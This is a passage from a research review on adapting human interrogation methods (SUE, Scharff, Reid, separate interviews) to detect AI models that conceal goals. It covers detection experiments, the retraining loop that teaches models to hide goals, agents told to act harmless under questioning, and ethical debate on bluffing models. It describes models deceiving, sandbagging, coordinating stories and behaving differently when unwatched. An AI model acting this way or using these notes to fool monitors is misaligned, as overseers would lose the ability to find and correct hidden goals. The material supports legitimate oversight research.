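Interviewers impose cognitive load on the assumption that lying and talking compete for limited mental capacity. This assumption is doubtful for a language model, which does not tire and can easily tell a story backwards when the whole story is in the text before it. The closest counterpart to limited capacity is the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Models have reasoned for longer before telling lies they were instructed to tell, so an interviewer could limit this reasoning and see whether the answers get worse.

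Imposing cognitive load on an AI by limiting the text it can write would probably be a mistake. It would worsen honest answers to hard questions as well as lies, and in reaction-time experiments on people, load narrowed the gap between lies and truths. The most accurate method for detecting lies that models were trained to tell also relies on the text that the limit would remove.

The devil's advocate method assumes that people argue better for what they believe than against it. Language models learn from arguments on all sides, and developers often train them to present opposing views fairly. An honest model may therefore argue equally well for and against its stated goal, which is the pattern the method attributes to liars. A model hiding its goal could also write a poor opposing argument on purpose to seem honest. Comparing the choices made by copies of the model avoids both problems,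 because the result doesn't depend on how well the model argues.

A model statement is an example of a very detailed account that the interviewer plays to the suspect. An AI can produce as much detail as the interviewer wants, so the amount it adds after a model statement is weak evidence of whether it is describing something that happened.

Accusatory questioning assumes that pressure affects the guilty more than the innocent. *Who's the Mole?* (2025) describes AgentXposed, a system that gives each agent in a group personality scores. When an agent's scores look abnormal, the system begins an interrogation based on the Reid technique. In the paper's example, one agent argued that the answer to a history question was the Battle of Uhud, when the accepted answer was the Battle of Badr. The system challenged the agent directly and looked for evasive justifications. An agent that had made an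 honest mistake might also have defended its answer.

Al-Lawati and colleagues put AgentXposed's questions to their agents and scored the answers with Bot-Mod's method. They got 0.638, little better than the 0.610 they got without asking any questions. Pressuring an AI also risks false confessions, since even ordinary questions led Llama 3.3 70B to admit to behaviours it had not been trained to have.

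### Human interview models as prompts

Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, turned six methods for interviewing people into prompts to find out whether a language model's training data had included information about a particular person or organisation. The six were PEACE, the cognitive interview, SUE, the Scharff technique, the Reid technique and a protocol for questioning children.

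Each prompt gave a name, usually with some related names as clues, and asked who or what it was. If the model had learned about a person, its answers to different versions of the prompt should repeat the same facts more often than if it had not. The researchers measured how similar the answers were, trained a statistical classifier on 1,600 names, half of them from the model's training data, and tested it on 400 others.

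The table gives the best balanced accuracy for people's names among four ways of classifying the answers.

| What the prompts varied | Human interview model behind it | OpenLLaMA-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Order of the clues | Cognitive interview and SUE | 93.0% | 88.3% |
| Randomness of the model's answers | PEACE, interviewing witnesses separately | 91.5% | 82.5% |
| Selection of clues | Cognitive interview and SUE | 91.3% | 83.5% |
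| One false clue at a time | Reid | 88.5% | 83.3% |
| Clues added one at a time | SUE and PEACE | 83.0% | 78.8% |

The best earlier method scored 75.5% on OpenLLaMA. The highest score for organisations on that model was 83.8%. Zhu and Yang could not check Qwen's training data directly, so they had to assume which names it contained.

The classifier may have partly detected whether the clues belonged together, which would not require the model to have learned about the person. The clues for a real person all came from one Wikipedia page. For the made-up people used as a comparison, the researchers joined parts of two names and took each clue from a different page. Qwen often replied that such a list looked like a random assortment.

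Adding clues one at a time gave the weakest results, but this is not evidence against SUE, because the model had not made any claim that a later clue could contradict. Zhu and Yang also compared each answer in this condition only with the one before it, while in the other conditions they compared all the answers with each other. They think this explains part of the gap.

The success with training data does not carry over directly to goals because the models were not concealing anything. Consistent answers showed that a model had learned about someone, but when the question is about a goal, they could come from an honest account or a well-practised denial. There is also no collection of 1,600 models with known natural goals to train a classifier on. The prompts were fixed in advance, so an interviewer could not follow up an evasive answer.

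### The techniques compared

The table summarises how well each technique suits questions about an AI system's goals.

| Technique | What it assumes | Does this hold for an AI system? | Adapted version | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUE | The suspect knows what he did but not what evidence exists | Partly: fresh copies lack the memory, and a model may expect complete logs | Ask first, then reveal test results or comparisons with other copies | Good for contradictions in people, indirect for AI |
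| Unexpected questions | Liars prepare only for questions they expect | Weakly: models improvise well | Ask what a professed goal implies, then test other copies | Helped to detect prompted goals in small models |
| Scharff claim | People correct or add to what the interviewer seems to know | It seems to for some small models | State a suspected goal openly as a guess | Helped in the same experiment |
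| Separate interviews | Liars who cannot confer will disagree | Partly: copies may invent the same answer | Question many copies and compare how often they agree | Similar comparisons worked for training data, where nothing was concealed |
| Checkable details | Liars avoid details that could expose them | Only if the model expects a check | Ask for details and look them up | No clear gain when nobody checked |
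| Imposed load | Lying uses up limited capacity | Doubtful | Restrict written reasoning | Mixed for people |
| Devil's advocate | People argue better for what they believe | Probably not | Compare choices instead of arguments | Moderate for people with strong opinions |
| Accusation | Pressure affects the guilty more | No good reason to think so | None worth recommending | Little gain, with a risk of false confessions |

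### Obstacles and possible replies

Models choose their words partly at random, so they often give different answers to the same question, and an honest model could contradict the evidence by accident. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest model has a 5% chance of contradicting each of five items of evidence, and a concealing model has a 30% chance. If the contradictions are independent, 23% of honest models and 83% of concealing ones will contradict at least one item. Two or more contradictions are much stronger evidence of concealment, since only 2% of honest models but 47% of concealing ones will produce them.

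The interviewer can also repeat each question from the same point in the conversation and use the majority answer, as Li and colleagues did. This doesn't help against a false story that the model tells every time. Zhu and Yang found that scattered answers were a sign that a model knew little about the subject, so a model whose answers about its goals vary widely may be guessing.

Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has a harmful goal but is not aware enough of it to report it, even if the model is honest. No interview could get such a model to confess. But they argue that the most dangerous models may need to be aware of their goals in many situations, because they would have to follow a complex plan over many conversations without being caught. Interviews are better suited to finding these models. If a model contradicts its test results out of ignorance,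 the developer has still found behaviour that needs correcting, even though the model did not lie.

Models may also know the interview literature, much of which is public. *PRISON* (2025) has language models play criminals. In one of its police interviews, the officer asks a suspect to answer without her partner's help, and the model playing the partner recognises the tactic and plans to keep their rehearsed stories consistent. Like a human suspect, though, a model can know the method without knowing the evidence, so it is more important for the developer to keep the evidence out of the model's training data and conversation than to keep the method out.

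Al-Lawati and colleagues tested a simple form of such preparation by adding a sentence to the malicious agents' instructions that told them to behave harmlessly if a moderator questioned them. In the familiar communities, Bot-Mod then caught slightly more of them (70.6%, up from 67.2%), apparently because their sudden claims of innocence did not resemble ordinary participants' answers. A language model that judged the answers to the same questions caught fewer (52.6%, down from 63.9%). One added sentence is a mild test, and a capable model that had studied Bot-Mod might imitate an ordinary participant better.

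Training that rewards passing the interview is a more serious problem. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a hidden goal, and the interview detects 14 of them. The developer retrains those 14 until they pass. If half lose the goal and half only learn to hide it better, 13 models still have hidden goals, and the interview can no longer detect any of them. This can happen whenever a developer uses the same test to train models and to check them.

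Developers can reduce this risk by teaching honesty with other material, as Li and colleagues did with school-level questions, and using the interview only for testing. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) found that, of the techniques tried, the best were prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception. Neither requires training on the interview. The developer would still have to avoid repeatedly choosing between models by their interview results, because this also favours models that pass.

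### Bluffing and trust

Some researchers question models with bluffs that no police force could use. In scripts from Hollinsworth and colleagues, the interviewer claims to be an agent of an "AI Oversight Bureau", cites a made-up transparency law or warns that models concealing hidden goals are destroyed. The interviewer calls an immediate denial a red flag in one script and treats a failure to admit uncertainty as proof of conditioning in another. A model with no hidden goal cannot clear itself by telling the truth in such an interview. These scripts may help test whether a detector works under pressure, but an admission they produce would be poor evidence of a goal.

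Bluffing could also make it harder for developers to reach agreements with AI systems later. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, a 2025 essay by Lukas Finnveden, argues that AIs already have good reason to distrust what people tell them, because developers control what they see and often test them in made-up situations. A model that receives a real offer of payment for evidence of its misalignment may suspect another test and keep quiet.

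The essay proposes three policies. Developers would neither lie about nor fake the kinds of situation in which they might want to make honest deals. They would choose a phrase, never lie to a model when that phrase is present, and filter it out of ordinary users' messages. They would compensate AIs that harmed their own interests by helping people, especially if someone had deceived those AIs.

The essay lists paying an AI for information about its goals among the situations where developers should be honest. It still allows staged tests of whether a model misbehaves, because these differ enough from negotiations. A developer could therefore use a staged test to gather evidence for a later interview and be honest in the interview itself.

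SUE fits this policy better than bluffing does. The shift-of-strategy approach fits less clearly, because it relies on the suspect overestimating what the interviewer knows. The developer could announce that interviewers may withhold evidence but will never claim evidence they lack. Models that are concealing something might then react as human suspects tended to when given this warning, contradicting the evidence less often but admitting more.

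Interviewers also need to keep their promises. One of Hollinsworth and colleagues' scripts in effect offers a deal by saying that voluntary disclosure can reduce penalties. The Redwood Research essay criticises an earlier experiment on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, because the researchers offered a deal and did nothing when the model confessed. It approves more of a later experiment in which researchers offered Anthropic's Claude a deal to reveal its misalignment and kept their main commitments. But some of what they told Claude about its training was false, and the essay recommends telling the model plainly which statements it can rely on.

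Even if the interviewer erases the conversation after a bluff, later models may learn about the bluff from published papers and transcripts. The essay expresses the hope that public promises of honesty will reach future models through their training data, and accounts of broken promises could reach them the same way.

Honesty also has a drawback, because developers sometimes need to test a model on every kind of lie it might meet, including fake offers. According to the essay, this is acceptable if the model knows it may face such lies. But a model that knows this will have little reason to trust a real offer. A company would have to decide for each model whether this testing or the model's trust matters more.

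Paying for a confession can also encourage false ones. According to the essay, a model's claim to be misaligned rules out only the possibility that it is honest, aligned and understands its own goals well, all at once. An aligned model might make the same claim to get the payment. Developers would therefore do better to pay for information they can check, such as a prediction of what other copies of the model will do when those copies think nobody is watching.
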